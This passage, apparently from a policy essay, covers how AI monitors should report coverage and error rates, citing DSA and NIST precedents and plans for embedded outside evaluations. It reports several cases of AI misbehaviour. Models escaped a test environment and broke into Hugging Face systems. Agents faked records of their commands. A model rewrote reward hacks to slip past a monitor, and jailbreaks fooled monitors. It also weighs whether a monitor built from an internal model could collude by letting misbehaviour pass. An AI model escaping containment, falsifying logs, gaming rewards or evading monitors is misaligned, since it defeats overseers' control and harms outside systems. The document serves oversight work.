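Monitors can cover most traffic and still leave out the riskiest part. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on those tests. The unmonitored traffic may have been a tiny share of the total, but it was much riskier than the rest. Reports should therefore give coverage separately for each context,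 especially where agents have dangerous tools.

Even monitored traffic can have incomplete records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face incident and estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques to fake the record of their commands. A monitor that reads only the transcripts can't catch misbehavior missing from them, so the operator should list missing and unreliable records among the known gaps.

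A catch rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic tested the monitoring of its training runs on known cases of reward hacking and reliably detected about 90%. It then let a model repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, and the catch rate for a capable, uncooperative model may lie between the two results. Publishing both, as Anthropic did, is more informative than publishing either one, and the same practice would suit the template's row on constructed attacks.

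### Two precedents for public error rates

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, requires online platforms to publish transparency reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation tools. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. An AI operator that measured its monitor's FPR in each language could likewise find that the monitor wrongly flags Portuguese conversations more often than English ones.

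The Act does not specify which error rate it means, and the choice matters a lot where violations are rare. In B, the example monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign cases, gives the wrong verdict in 1% of all cases, and misses 10% of misbehavior, while 92% of its flags are wrong. A platform could truthfully publish any of these figures as its error rate. A rule for AI monitors should specify the numerator and denominator of each rate.

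The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition in a way that makes groups easier to compare. For its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. It kept each algorithm's threshold fixed and measured, for each demographic group, how often the algorithm matched two different people and how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person. The rate of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of failures to match usually varied by less than a factor of 3. In US police photographs, false matches were most common for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people.

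That difference appeared in the results because NIST used the same threshold for every group. Separate thresholds set to equalize the groups' false match rates would have hidden it, but people would still encounter it wherever a system applies one threshold to everyone. An AI operator should likewise publish FPRs at the thresholds it actually uses, with separate rates for each language and other group within a context. If it uses different thresholds in different contexts, it can also report results at one shared threshold.

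NIST also knew who was in each photograph, so it could measure both kinds of error on as many pairs as it liked. An AI operator can come close to this for false alarms but not for misses.

### Claims for outside evaluators to test

NIST ran its tests itself, but nearly all published figures on AI monitors come from the companies that operate them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want the figures checked.

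METR made a first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and missed the helper agents that a main agent starts. Simple jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) also reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack. A catch rate measured on ordinary constructed attacks would not have revealed these weaknesses.

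Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to become continuous, with assessors given the same kind of access as employees and a detailed public report published at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not merely unflattering findings. Frequent reports are also useful for tracking error rates, because both base rates and monitors change within months.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) favors organizing this work around specific safety claims made by a developer. Evaluators inside the company then try to verify or disprove the claims and report publicly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this approach to monitors with six claims, including that monitors run in every internal deployment context, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment (roughly, an AI agent operating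 inside the company outside its control), and that they can be trusted.

These claims need very different amounts of evidence. Evaluators can disprove the claim about coverage by finding a single unmonitored context. They can't test the claim about detection until it specifies a minimum TPR. If the monitors caught all of 59 independent staged attacks, evaluators could be 95% confident that the TPR for such attacks was above 95%. If the monitors missed one, evaluators would need about 93 attacks in total to support the same conclusion. Either result would apply only to similar attacks in the same context, so evaluators would need ten sets of attacks to test ten contexts with different tools.

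Whether a monitor can be trusted matters because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If such a monitor deliberately let misbehavior pass, evaluators would see few flags and few false alarms, just as they would in a context where agents behave well. Evaluators could look for this by adding known attacks to the monitor's ordinary workload without any sign that they are tests.

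Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a trial of this kind of access. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control during training, evaluations and internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under. Readers will need that information to interpret a finding of no subversion, just as they need to know how many unflagged sessions reviewers checked before they can interpret a report of no misses.
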